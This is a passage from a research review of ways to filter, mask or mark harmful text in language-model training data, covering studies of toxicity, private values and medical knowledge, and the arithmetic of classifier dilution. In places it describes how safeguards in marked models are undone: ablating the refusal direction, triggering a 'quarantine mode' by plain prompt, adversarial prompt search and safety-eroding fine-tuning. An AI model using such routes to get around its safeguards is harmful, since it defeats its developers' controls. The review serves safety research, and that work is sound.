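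This supports the idea that a minority of tokens carries an outsized share of dangerous knowledge, and that software can find them. The method also scores tokens by their effect, which addresses the problem that a token can be about a subject without making the model better at it. But the researchers used the test itself to choose the tokens, which a developer filtering a whole corpus could not do for every dangerous ability. The rise in loss was small in absolute terms. The researchers also did not compare their method with dropping whole documents, so the experiment does not show that filtering by token works better for this subject.

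### Masking what surprises a reference model

Private information suits the token approach particularly well, because the unwanted part is often a short string inside a useful document. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for such strings without training a classifier. They relied instead on how hard it is for a model to predict a password or an account number it has never seen.

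Their method uses a publicly available reference model, which did not train on the private data, to give every token in each training example a probability. The researchers slide a window, typically four tokens wide, along the text and average the negative log probabilities inside it. Random strings score higher than ordinary code, which is fairly predictable. The method selects any window whose average reaches a threshold. In the main experiment on private values, the researchers masked a token only if all four windows that covered it were selected, which kept one odd token from causing its neighbors to be masked. They also masked exact repeats of a selected string elsewhere in the same person's data. The masked tokens stay in the input, so this is loss masking in the sense used above.

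To test the method, the researchers wrote 11,250 training conversations about a coding library called ExStruct. They chose it because it came out after the training data cutoff of their model, GPT-OSS-20B, which could solve none of their ExStruct tasks before fine-tuning. In 10,000 of the conversations they planted one of 100 invented private values, such as a username or a recovery code, so that each value appeared 100 times. After fine-tuning, they simulated an attack by giving the model roughly the first three-quarters of each value and letting it guess the rest 128 times. They counted a success if any guess came close to the hidden part.

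After ordinary fine-tuning, an attacker recovered 66.3% of the private values, compared with 2.3% after the strongest masking. Masking the same number of tokens at random did not help, and the attacker still recovered between 66% and 80%. Each value occurs 100 times and random masks cover a different part of it each time, so the model probably learns the whole string eventually. In a repeat of the test with a much smaller model trained from scratch, targeted masking reduced recovery from 97% to 2%, while random masking left it above 90%.

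The researchers also compared several things one could do with the same flagged tokens.

| Treatment of the flagged tokens | Private values recovered | Coding tasks solved | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 66.3% | 60.6% | 3 |
| Mask their loss | 2.3% | 66.9% | 3 |
| Mask their loss and hide them from the rest of the text | 4.0% | 67.7% | 1 |
| Drop every example that contains one | 2.0% | 28.0% | 1 |

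The method in the last row is the closest this work comes to document filtering. It protected the private values just as well, but the model solved fewer than half as many coding tasks. The comparison is lopsided because nearly every example contained a planted value or a false alarm, so dropping them all left only 293 conversations. The researchers kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model went over those conversations about 77 times, compared with twice for the other methods. The result shows how badly document filtering can do when almost every useful document is mixed, which is rarely true of the web as a whole.

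The third row is the closest to token removal, since later tokens can no longer use the hidden ones, but it did no better than masking alone. An account number gives a model very little help in predicting the code that follows it, so hiding it makes little difference. Hiding a medical passage matters more, because the sentences after it build on it. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning tests, removal was clearly harder to undo than masking.

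A second experiment tested coding style instead of private values. The researchers invented ten programmers, each with a harmless habit such as ending every statement with a semicolon or doubling every pair of parentheses, and fine-tuned the model on their code. The model then showed the relevant habit in 23.6% of test tasks. Surprise Masking reduced this to 1.3%, close to the 1.0% achieved by masking exactly the right tokens. A filter that OpenAI had trained to find personal information did not help, because coding habits are not among the categories it detects.

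However, masking the same number of tokens at random reduced the habits to 8.5%, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not depend on which tokens were masked. The evidence that surprise identifies the right tokens is therefore weaker for style than for private values.

### What a wrong mask costs

Surprise Masking flags a lot of harmless text, as would any token filter that aims for high recall. If a filter caught 90% of the harmful tokens on Page A and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, it would flag 54 harmful tokens and 194 harmless ones, a precision of only 22%.

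This matters little in training. The model still learns to predict 1,746 of the hobbyist's tokens, and under loss masking it still receives the other 194 as context. The same ordinary words and phrases also occur in many other documents. Tyagi and colleagues add that text that is surprising but not private is sometimes gibberish, which a model is better off not learning.

For a developer who wants to publish the cleaned page, the same 194 mistakes are serious. Each one blacks out a word in a harmless article, and no other document makes up for the loss. When Tyagi and colleagues tested their method on real code containing credentials, the reference model gave a character of a credential a lower probability than an ordinary character about 90% of the time. Yet the F1 score was only 0.47, because ordinary characters are so much more common that any threshold masked too many of them. On a broad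 collection of personal information, the method scored 0.28, against 0.79 for a classifier trained for the purpose. Token removal falls between these two cases, since the model trains on text with holes in it but nobody has to read that text.

Masking the wrong tokens can also hurt training. In the style experiment, the model solved 38% of its coding tasks under the mildest masking and 21% under a more aggressive setting. When the same larger number of tokens was masked at random, it solved 34%. Surprising tokens seem to have been more useful than average ones, probably because they included the names and habits of an unfamiliar library, which the model needed to learn. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that they measured usefulness on a single coding library and trained only a 124-million-parameter model from scratch. They offer no formal guarantee of privacy.

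Surprise is also a poor guide to harm. A reference model trained on most of the public web may assign high probability to the dangerous passage in Page A, and the method would then keep the passage. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a scoring rule that tracks harm more closely but requires an unsafe model. The rule uses two reference models, one that has lost some of its safety training and one tuned for the useful task, and masks the tokens that are much more likely under the first than under the second.

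All these methods assume that the unwanted trait is confined to particular tokens, which is doubtful for some traits. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to make a model use less bold type. They deleted every bold marker from its fine-tuning data, which can be done without a classifier and without errors. The model used bold in just as many answers as before. Rosser and Lee suspect that it had learned the habit earlier in training, along with the rest of a chatbot's manner, and that almost any fine-tuning brought it out. The semicolons in Tyagi and colleagues' experiment came only from the fine-tuning data, so masking them there was enough. Removing the bold type would probably require editing the earlier data as well.

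## The case for keeping the harmful passage and marking it

Some researchers want a model to learn to understand harmful text without learning to produce it. People will show the finished model insults, threats and propaganda even if its developer left such text out of the corpus, and a model trained on little of it may fail to recognize it. These researchers would keep both Page A and Essay B in the corpus and either mark the harmful part or change its loss so that the model does not learn to imitate it.

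The argument is at least as old as Jeff Wu's 2021 essay *Filtering vs finetuning*. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that content filters had significant effects on a model, which fine-tuning reduced but did not remove. The researchers concluded that a developer may have to choose between a model that identifies toxic text well and one that rarely generates it. Toxicity filtering also lowered performance on most kinds of question answering, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

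### What toxic text adds

Li and colleagues think this choice is easier than it looks, because most people now use models that developers have adjusted after pretraining. If toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, the adjustment may work better and leave the model less toxic than one trained only on clean text.

The reasoning depends on how models store concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap, and pushing the model away from one concept also moves it along others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

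Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that a developer can change one concept without touching the rest. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones. The gap closed as the researchers added data about the rare concepts. If toxicity is a rare concept in a clean corpus, suppressing it should do more damage to other abilities.

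They then trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the C4 web corpus plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. As the share rose, the models became steadily better at detecting toxic statements. A moderate amount of 4chan text also raised scores on the MMLU knowledge test, but those models had trained on more text in total, which may account for some of the gain.

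The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate toxic from harmless statements. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the model trained on none. More important for suppression, the first model had more components on which a probe was highly accurate. Steering, which shifts a model's activations while it writes, works best on such components.

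Adding more 4chan text to pretraining made the model's output more toxic when it was not steered. With steering, some 4chan text made the output less toxic, until the share became too large and toxicity rose again. Li and colleagues do not recommend a 25% share and included it only to make sure they found the best one. Their experiment is good evidence that exposure helps recognition and that a developer can use the result, but it is not evidence about mixed documents, because the researchers treated the 4chan posts as toxic throughout.

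### Learning from a passage without learning to write it

Wang and colleagues tried to train a model to recognize toxic text without producing it. Their method, Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG), leaves harmful tokens in the input and either masks their loss or applies the unlikelihood penalty described earlier. Rathi and Radford used the same masking to reduce a model's knowledge of medicine, whereas Wang and colleagues use it so that a model will know more about toxicity than if the developer had dropped the documents.

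The method works because the loss on later, harmless tokens also trains the model to process the harmful ones. Suppose the historian in Essay B follows the quotation with "This is false, because the census of that year shows the opposite." A model can predict those words better if it has identified what the pamphlet claims. At each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, and a mechanism called attention lets later positions use the hidden states of earlier ones. When the model predicts the historian's words badly, training traces the error back through attention to the hidden states at the quoted words and adjusts the parameters that produced them. Over many documents, those hidden states come to contain information that helps predict a rebuttal.

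How much the model learns this way depends on the text that follows. The historian may respond to the quotation for the next 500 words. The hobbyist on Page A may give a dangerous detail and return to the hobby. In that case, little of the later text depends on the passage, so training does little to make the model represent it well.

For their main test, Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B near the end of its pretraining and repeated about the last 4 billion tokens, replacing some of the original documents with Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. The Reddit documents came to 212 million tokens, about 5% of the total, and a little under half of those tokens were in sentences that the filter's classifier scored as harmless. Masking covered every sentence that was possibly or definitely toxic, while the penalty covered only the definitely toxic ones.

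The researchers compared these models with the original OLMo 1B, a model trained normally on all the Reddit text, and a model trained only on that text's harmless sentences. To measure toxic output, they had each model continue 2,000 prompts from a public test set and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity rater. To measure recognition, they trained a probe on each model's final hidden states to separate toxic from harmless comments. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

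Normal training on the Reddit text produced the most toxic output. The original model produced the least but was the worst at recognizing toxicity, and the harmless Reddit sentences did not help it. Both SLUNG versions recognized toxicity better than even the normally trained model, while producing much less of it. The ranking held after the researchers tuned all the models to follow instructions.

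Wang and colleagues describe this as better understanding without more toxic generation, which is slightly too strong. The original model had the lowest toxicity score, and when the researchers injected up to 320 million toxic tokens in shorter runs, toxicity rose under masking too, though far less than under normal training. The penalty led to worse predictions than masking on harmless Reddit text that the models had not seen, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) of 17.9 compared with 17.1. The researchers suspect that the penalty pushes a model away from anything that resembles Reddit.

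### The authors without names

A second experiment tested whether a model can learn facts about a person without learning to write their name. Wang and colleagues had copyright in mind, since a developer may want a model to know about a protected work without reproducing it. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors. The model trained only on the answers, and the researchers treated the authors' names as the high-risk tokens. They asked the model the questions and had another language model grade its replies.

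| Training | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (OLMo 1B) | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Direct training on the answers | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The models with masked or penalized names answered with "he" or "she" and still gave many of the right facts. Compared with direct training, masking led to about a quarter fewer fully correct answers, and the penalty led to about a fifth fewer.

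The low naming rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The untouched model had not been trained on anything about these people, yet it wrote their names in 57.5% of its replies because it copied them from the questions. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model repeats a name from the question. A harder test would describe an author and ask for the name.

In this experiment, the names were masked but the facts were not, so the model had a direct training signal for every fact it later recalled. Rathi and Radford masked the medical facts, and their models scored close to chance on medical exams even though the medical text stayed in context. Masking a passage seems to leave a model able to tell what kind of passage it is, which is enough for moderating comments but falls well short of knowing what the passage contains.

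Wang and colleagues also don't know how SLUNG behaves over a whole pretraining run. They continued training an existing model because training one from scratch was beyond their budget, and that model had already learned to write from a corpus with little toxic text. They name training from scratch as the next step, along with studying whether SLUNG makes a model harder to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring its safeguards).

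### Marking sentences and pages

The other approach trains on the harmful text with the normal loss but adds a mark, so that the model learns to produce such text only after the mark. Much of the later work builds on an early experiment by Korbak and colleagues, in which a toxicity classifier chose a "good" or "bad" control token for each sentence.

Each sentence gets its own mark, so a mixed document stays whole. On Page A, "bad" would go before each sentence of the dangerous passage, if the classifier recognized it, and "good" before the hobbyist's other sentences. In Essay B, the marks would alternate, with "bad" before the pamphlet's sentences and "good" before most of the historian's. Earlier researchers had usually marked whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that marking sentences worked substantially better.

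Their models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score of the models' text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with control tokens. Dropping the worst-scoring documents also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than any other method did on two of the three tasks tested, avoiding personal information and writing tidy Python code. Control tokens mostly preserved the ability to understand text, though the filtered model did better on a test of writing working code.

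Maini and colleagues work with larger units. They rate text from 0 (safe) to 5, and a long page takes the rating of its worst chunk. A language model rewrites pages rated 1 to 3. Pages rated 4 or 5 become conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. A further step turns these conversations into articles with a moral lesson. If Page A received a 2, most of the hobby article would probably survive in new wording. If it received a 4, a refusal would replace the article, and almost nothing about the hobby would remain. The warning tokens described earlier also cover harmless sentences.

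The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on progressively richer mixtures and measured how often each complied with harmful requests. To make the test harder, they first tuned the models to be safe and then fine-tuned them on ordinary math problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
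| Text rated 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tokens | about 8% |

The second row is the best evidence here against simply dropping documents, because the model trained on the cleanest data was the easiest to misuse. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe patterns. But the gap is only five percentage points, and the larger gains in later rows come from text that demonstrates refusing, which a developer could also add to a filtered corpus.

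For the last row, the program also discards half of the candidate continuations at each step of writing, keeping those least likely to be followed by the warning token. In the researchers' own test, the safer models did not refuse more harmless requests. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a different test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, in which the released model refused 33% of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of their own models.

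### Adding a comment, or marking a whole training stage

Minder and colleagues keep every document and add a reflection to some of them. They rate documents with the classifier from Maini and colleagues and select everything rated 3 or higher, plus an equal amount of harmless text, which together make up about 10% of all documents. A language model then writes a first-person reflection on each selected document, guided by a written list of values. The reflections average 53 tokens and increase the corpus by about 0.5%. The researchers then train a separate model with normal loss on the documents and reflections, excluding only the marker that introduces each reflection.

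The unit is again the document, and placing the reflection at a random point causes a problem for mixed documents. The reflection's writer sees only the text before that point. If the dangerous passage is in the middle of Page A, roughly half of all possible reflections would come before it and comment on an innocent hobby. In those cases, the model would read the harmful passage with no warning.

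Among the researchers' larger models, with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, those trained with reflections throughout pretraining followed the list of values more closely and resisted jailbreaks better than both an ordinary model and a filtered run that excluded harmful documents from the loss. On moral dilemmas they had not trained on, they chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. On smaller models, the difference was only about 2 points, so the effect may grow with scale, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

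In one of their smaller experiments, the researchers kept the reflections but masked the loss on the harmful documents, and the model followed the values about as poorly as an ordinary one. This might mean a model has to learn the harmful text itself before a comment on it helps. But replacing the reflections with third-person ones or plain summaries had much the same effect, so the method may simply be sensitive to any change.

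O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) mark a training context in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They address a problem that arises after pretraining, when a developer fine-tunes a model on examples that teach something useful and something harmful together. The researchers took conversations with dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice and rewrote them in German, in capital letters, as poetry or in the style of Shakespeare. They wanted the model to learn the style but not the bad advice. No filter could remove one and keep the other, because the same words carry both.

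Researchers invented a new token that names a special mode. Before fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents describing AI systems that misbehave in this mode and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice with an instruction that it was in the mode, and tested it without that instruction. Misaligned answers fell from 49% to 21% on questions like those in the training data and from 41% to 17% on other tests, while the styles carried over. This method marks every example in the fine-tuning stage, so a mixed document stays whole with no mark inside it.

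Inoculation prompting, a much simpler method, did at least as well as the invented token. The developer fine-tunes the model with an instruction that openly tells it to give harmful advice, then removes the instruction. This led to fewer bad answers on questions like those in the training data and similar results on other questions. The invented token also depended on settings that the researchers had tuned for one model. The same settings did little for a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results at 550 billion. The benefit also shrank with six times as many synthetic documents, perhaps because descriptions of misbehavior began to outweigh the statements confining it to the special mode.

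### Can someone still get the harmful behavior out?

The main objection to marking is that the model has learned the harmful behavior and someone may find a way to bring it out. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to control tokens in particular. They argue that a model with control tokens was trained to write the harmful text, and that anyone who can download the model can study or manipulate the signal that keeps it from doing so.

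The experiments give this objection a good deal of support. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that drew out bad text. The control-token model's scores were still rising after ten rounds, though on toxicity and personal information they stayed far below those of ordinary models. O'Brien, Young and colleagues found that a model can enter the special mode without the secret token. Telling it in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the share of misaligned answers from 21% to 51% on questions similar to the training data.

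Minder and colleagues tried removing the direction in a model's activations that governs refusal, which anyone with the weights can do. All their models lost their resistance to jailbreaks, and the models with reflections lost the most. The researchers suggest that a clearer internal representation of harm may be easier for an attacker to find and cancel. If so, the clear representation of toxicity that Li and colleagues want for steering a model away from toxic output would also help an attacker undo that steering.

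A defender of marking can reply that dropping documents does not remove this kind of behavior either. In the search by Korbak and colleagues, the adversary also got progressively worse text from the filtered models. If neither method removes the ability, a model that behaves well by default and can identify abuse is better.

Marks also seem to have a more lasting effect when models see them early in training. In the experiments of Maini and colleagues, models that saw the warning token throughout pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with about 30% for models that saw it only during later instruction training. In the experiments of Minder and colleagues, further training on chemistry lessons raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, with or without reflections in pretraining. But the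 models with reflections from the start still followed the list of values better than the others, and mixing a small amount of safety data into the chemistry lessons restored the refusals.

These replies are reasonable for insults and for a model's general conduct, particularly if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can block the marker tokens. They are weak for Page A, because its 60 tokens are technical information and the model still learns to predict them at full weight when they are marked. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning because the knowledge was mostly missing. A marked model would have the knowledge, so an attacker would only have to get past the mark.

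The recognition argument is weaker for Page A as well. A developer who wants to detect questions about weapons can train a small separate classifier on the dangerous text, as Chen and colleagues did for their filter, and keep that text out of the main model. This works less well for Essay B, because people will ask the main model to discuss the pamphlet.

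## How well a short harmful passage can be detected in a long document

Dropping, masking and marking all depend on a classifier that can find the harmful text, even when it is as short as the 60-token passage in Page A.

Suppose a classifier scores every token between 0 and 1, giving each harmful token 0.9 and every other token 0.02. These numbers are invented, and no real classifier is this consistent. Even with a classifier this accurate, a document filter can miss Page A because it has to combine the page's 2,000 token scores into one.

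### The arithmetic of dilution

The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, as the rule that Korbak and colleagues describe does with sentences. For the two example documents the averages are

Page A: (60 × 0.9 + 1,940 × 0.02) / 2,000 ≈ 0.05

Essay B: (150 × 0.9 + 850 × 0.02) / 1,000 ≈ 0.15

A page with nothing harmful in it averages 0.02 and a manual that is harmful throughout averages 0.9, so Page A looks almost harmless. The developer could catch it by lowering the threshold to 0.04, but that could also flag harmless pages. A gardening article about pesticides, for example, might score 0.05 on every token, giving it a slightly higher average than Page A. An average cannot distinguish a page that is slightly suspicious throughout from a page with one dangerous passage.

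The usual remedy is to score the document in chunks and use the highest score, as the filters of O'Brien and colleagues and Maini and colleagues do. If the passage in Page A falls inside one 200-token chunk, that chunk averages (60 × 0.9 + 140 × 0.02) / 200, or about 0.28, which is six times the page's overall average and well above the pesticide article's score. Smaller chunks raise the score further.

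| How the filter scores the document | Harmless page | Page A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Highest 200-token chunk | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Highest 60-token chunk | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The table assumes that the harmful tokens are all together and that a chunk lines up with them. If the historian scattered the pamphlet evenly through the essay, with 30 of its tokens in every 200, each 200-token chunk would average 0.15 and chunking would not help.

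Chunking also gives the filter more chances to flag a harmless page by mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, a harmless 2,000-token page split into ten chunks has a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of being flagged at least once. With 60-token chunks, the page has about 33 chunks and the chance rises to 28%. To bring the rate back to 1% per page with ten chunks, the developer would have to lower the per-chunk rate to about 0.1%, which would require a higher threshold and cause the filter to miss more harmful passages. The real rate for ten chunks is probably somewhat below 10% because mistakes cluster. An article on pesticides may trigger the filter in several chunks, while most pages trigger it in none.

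O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist has the same weakness, because a long document is more likely than a short one to contain two listed terms by chance.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of several large training corpora, gives an example of the highest-score rule. A classifier trained on Wikipedia and Twitter text scored each sentence separately, and a document counted as toxic if any of its sentences did. This rule marked 5.75% of the documents in C4 as toxic, while a list of offensive words marked 0.01%. A low figure is expected from the word list because C4's makers had already used their own list to remove pages. The classifier may have found toxicity that a word list misses, but the gap may also come largely from false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless sentences, about 6% of harmless 20-sentence documents would count as toxic.

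### What a short input window misses

Many classifiers cannot process a whole web page at once. The small models that developers usually fine-tune for this work often accept at most 512 tokens at a time. If such a model processes only the start of each document, it covers about a quarter of Page A, and a 60-token passage placed at random would fall entirely within that part only 23% of the time.

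Reading the page in successive chunks solves this, but a chunk boundary can split the passage. If half of it falls at the end of one 200-token chunk and half at the start of the next, each chunk averages 0.15 instead of 0.28. Overlapping the chunks by 100 tokens guarantees that at least one contains the whole passage. It also raises the number of chunks from 10 to 19, which nearly doubles the computation and adds chances for false alarms.

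Changing the chunk size doesn't help when the harm depends on passages that are far apart. An article might list materials in its second paragraph and explain how to use them in its last, so that neither chunk looks dangerous alone. Chunking can also make harmless text look harmful. If the historian in Essay B introduces the pamphlet in one chunk and quotes it in the next, a classifier may mistake the quotation for the historian's own view.

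### Giving the whole document to a language model

A language model with a long input window can in principle avoid these problems, since it reads the passage and its surroundings together. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested how well this works in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from three public datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens. They then asked three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to return the numbers of the harmful sentences.

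To isolate the effect of dilution, one experiment fixed the number of harmful sentences and added harmless ones. Recall and precision both fell as the list grew. The models still estimated quite accurately how many sentences were harmful, but increasingly picked the wrong ones. A rough estimate of how much harm a document contains may be enough for a developer who wants to drop the whole document, but masking the harmful part requires knowing where it is.

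In lists of 1,500 tokens, a quarter of them harmful, the models found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last. They also detected explicit abuse more reliably than implied hostility, so a pamphlet in polite language would be harder to catch than one full of slurs.

Asking a model about one sentence at a time removes dilution but produces far too many flags. On the toxic comments, where about 11% of sentences were toxic, Llama 3 found 98% of them with a precision of only 28%. Qwen 2.5 did best, with a recall of 94% and a precision of 47%, which means it wrongly flagged about 13% of harmless sentences. Page A has roughly 67 sentences if each is 30 tokens long, so at that rate Qwen would flag about eight harmless sentences along with the two or so dangerous ones. A filter that dropped every page with a flagged sentence would drop almost every harmless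 page of that length.

An article about a hobby should produce fewer false alarms than a set of heated online comments, so these figures are too pessimistic for Page A. Other features of the experiment could make them too optimistic. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists consist of unrelated sentences, and they suspect this may make the task easier because the models do not have to follow harmful content through a continuous text. Most of their tests also had at least 5% harmful text, whereas Page A has 3%. However, they used medium-sized models without fine-tuning, and larger or specially trained ones would probably do better.

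### What rejected documents contain

Whether dilution and over-removal matter in practice depends on how mixed real documents are. Wang and colleagues measured how mixed toxicity was in the Reddit documents from their SLUNG experiment, all of which had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. They gave each token its sentence's score from Dolma's classifier.

| Sentence score (0 to 1) | Label | Tokens | Share |
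|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | Not toxic | 97 million | 46% |
| 0.0001 to 0.99 | Possibly toxic | 81 million | 38% |
| Above 0.99 | Definitely toxic | 34 million | 16% |

For each definitely toxic token, the rejected documents contained almost three that the classifier labeled clearly harmless. Dropping the documents whole would have removed all 97 million of those harmless tokens.

However, Wang and colleagues drew the sample entirely from rejected documents, so it cannot be used to estimate how many toxic passages were hidden by dilution in documents that passed. The totals also pool all the documents, so they would be the same whether every document was 16% toxic or a few were toxic throughout and the rest nearly clean. The case for filtering by token is much stronger if every document is partly toxic. Reddit text is also a poor guide to web articles or scientific papers.

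The labels are uncertain because the same classifier helped define the rejected set and judged its contents. The middle category covers almost the whole range of scores. Even if the classifier is right about the two extremes, the toxic share of the sample could be anywhere from 16% to 54%, depending on how much of the middle category is toxic. Wang and colleagues kept that category out of the unlikelihood penalty because including it made the model slightly worse. When the penalty is applied to a false alarm, the model learns to avoid ordinary text.

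### Filters that disagree

A sentence that one filter rejects may pass another. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared seven filters on the same five samples of about 100,000 English documents each, taken from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They looked for mentions of people whose gender and origin they could establish from Wikidata, a public database, and measured the share of those mentions that each filter would remove, separately for Western men, Western women, and men and women of post-colonial origin.

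| Filter | Mentions removed, lowest to highest of the four groups |
|---|---|
| C4 word list | 1.6% to 4.2% |
| List of hate terms (HateBase) | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Perspective API (Google's toxicity classifier) | 0.11% to 0.13% |
| Dolma's classifier for hate | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| profanity-check (used for an open corpus called the Pile) | 0.21% to 0.89% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 11.2% to 17.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1% to 44.6% |

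The two filters at the bottom remove documents that differ too much from a sample of text that developers regard as good. They do not test for harm. OpenWebText is a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for.

Of the three toxicity classifiers, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective did, and Dolma's classifier flagged 77% of them. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did, and the two agreed on only about a quarter of the sentences that either one flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier set the threshold for Perspective and profanity-check at a probability of 0.8, and a different threshold would change the overlap. Still, developers will mask or remove quite different sentences depending on which of these classifiers they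 use.

The word lists disagree because they match different kinds of terms. The C4 list's most frequent matches were sexual terms, while the hate list's included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". The hate list can therefore match harmless documents, since a history of slavery would almost certainly contain "slave" and a biography would almost certainly contain "married to".

In this test, quality filters kept most of the sentences that a word list or a toxicity classifier had flagged, and kept them at a higher rate than sentences in general. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90.5% of the flagged ones (the paper gives 90.5% in one place and 93.5% in another). The filter based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Dilution may be part of the reason, since these filters score a whole document and one hateful sentence hardly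 changes the score of a well-written page. Another part may be that many of the flagged sentences were harmless and did not need to be removed.

Stranisci and Hardmeier examined only text that names identifiable people, so their test doesn't cover abuse aimed at a group without naming anyone, or technical information like that in Page A.

An audit by Minder and colleagues suggests that a filter's severity scores can be unreliable too. The classifier they took from Maini and colleagues rated 4.7% of documents 3 or more out of 5, the range they treated as harmful. When the documents were re-annotated, 85% of those rated 3 and 98% of those rated 4 received a lower score, and only about 3% of those rated 5 kept it. Documents with lowered scores may still be harmful, and the audit's figures don't measure how many harmful documents the classifier missed. But Maini and colleagues' rewriting scheme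 relies on these ratings to treat mildly and severely unsafe pages differently.

### How to label a single token

A token filter avoids dilution because it doesn't combine its token scores into one document score. But training it requires labels showing which tokens are harmful, and very few such labels exist. Rathi and Radford had to create their own for medicine.

Rathi and Radford began with a public sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity at each token into features, only a few of which are active at once, and many features correspond to a recognizable topic. This one had about 16,000 features. One language model wrote a description of each, such as "references to health and medical information", and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers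 had 600 medical ones.

They labeled a token medical if at least two of these features had activations on it at least four standard deviations above their averages. They required two because some feature descriptions were wrong or too broad, and a general health feature may also respond to ordinary biochemistry.

Next, any token beside one already labeled medical was also labeled medical if at least one medical feature was even weakly active on it. The researchers repeated this until no more labels changed. In "insert the catheter", the first step might label only "catheter", and the spreading could then add "insert the". The researchers chose the cutoffs mostly by looking at the results and describe the labels as noisy in systematic ways.

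Running a model the size of Gemma over an entire corpus would cost too much, so the researchers used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. They labeled 128,000 documents, about three-quarters of them academic texts and the rest web pages, and took 8.2 million tokens from them, half medical and half not. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading the text from left to right and the other from right to left. A linear classifier then turns the two models' internal representations into a score.

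The small models did better than ModernBERT-large, a larger general-purpose model. On test tokens from web pages, ModernBERT-large (395 million parameters) reached an F1 of 0.812, and the final classifier (224 million parameters) reached 0.894. Part of the gain came from training the small models on a mixture that was half medical papers, and part from making them bigger.

The researchers also trained a document classifier on top of the same small models, using labels from Claude Sonnet 4, and it reached an F1 of 0.941. That score does not show that filtering by document is more accurate, because it measures agreement with Claude about whether a whole text is medical, while the token score measures agreement with the autoencoder's noisy labels for single words. Only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so dropping those documents would have given a token-level F1 of at most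 0.67, even if they had contained every medical token in the corpus.

F1 also depends on how common the target is, because the same error rate on harmless text produces more false alarms when there is more of it. The 0.894 is for detecting medical text in educational web pages, and the same classifier would score lower in a corpus where medical text was rare. Tyagi and colleagues avoid this dependence in part of their evaluation of Surprise Masking by reporting recall alongside the share of other text that the method leaves alone.

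### What happens when the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford tested several kinds of labeling error by training models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The first test was the most direct. They took the final classifier's output, which disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and flipped each label at random with some probability r. If the original accuracy is a, the new error rate is

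1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

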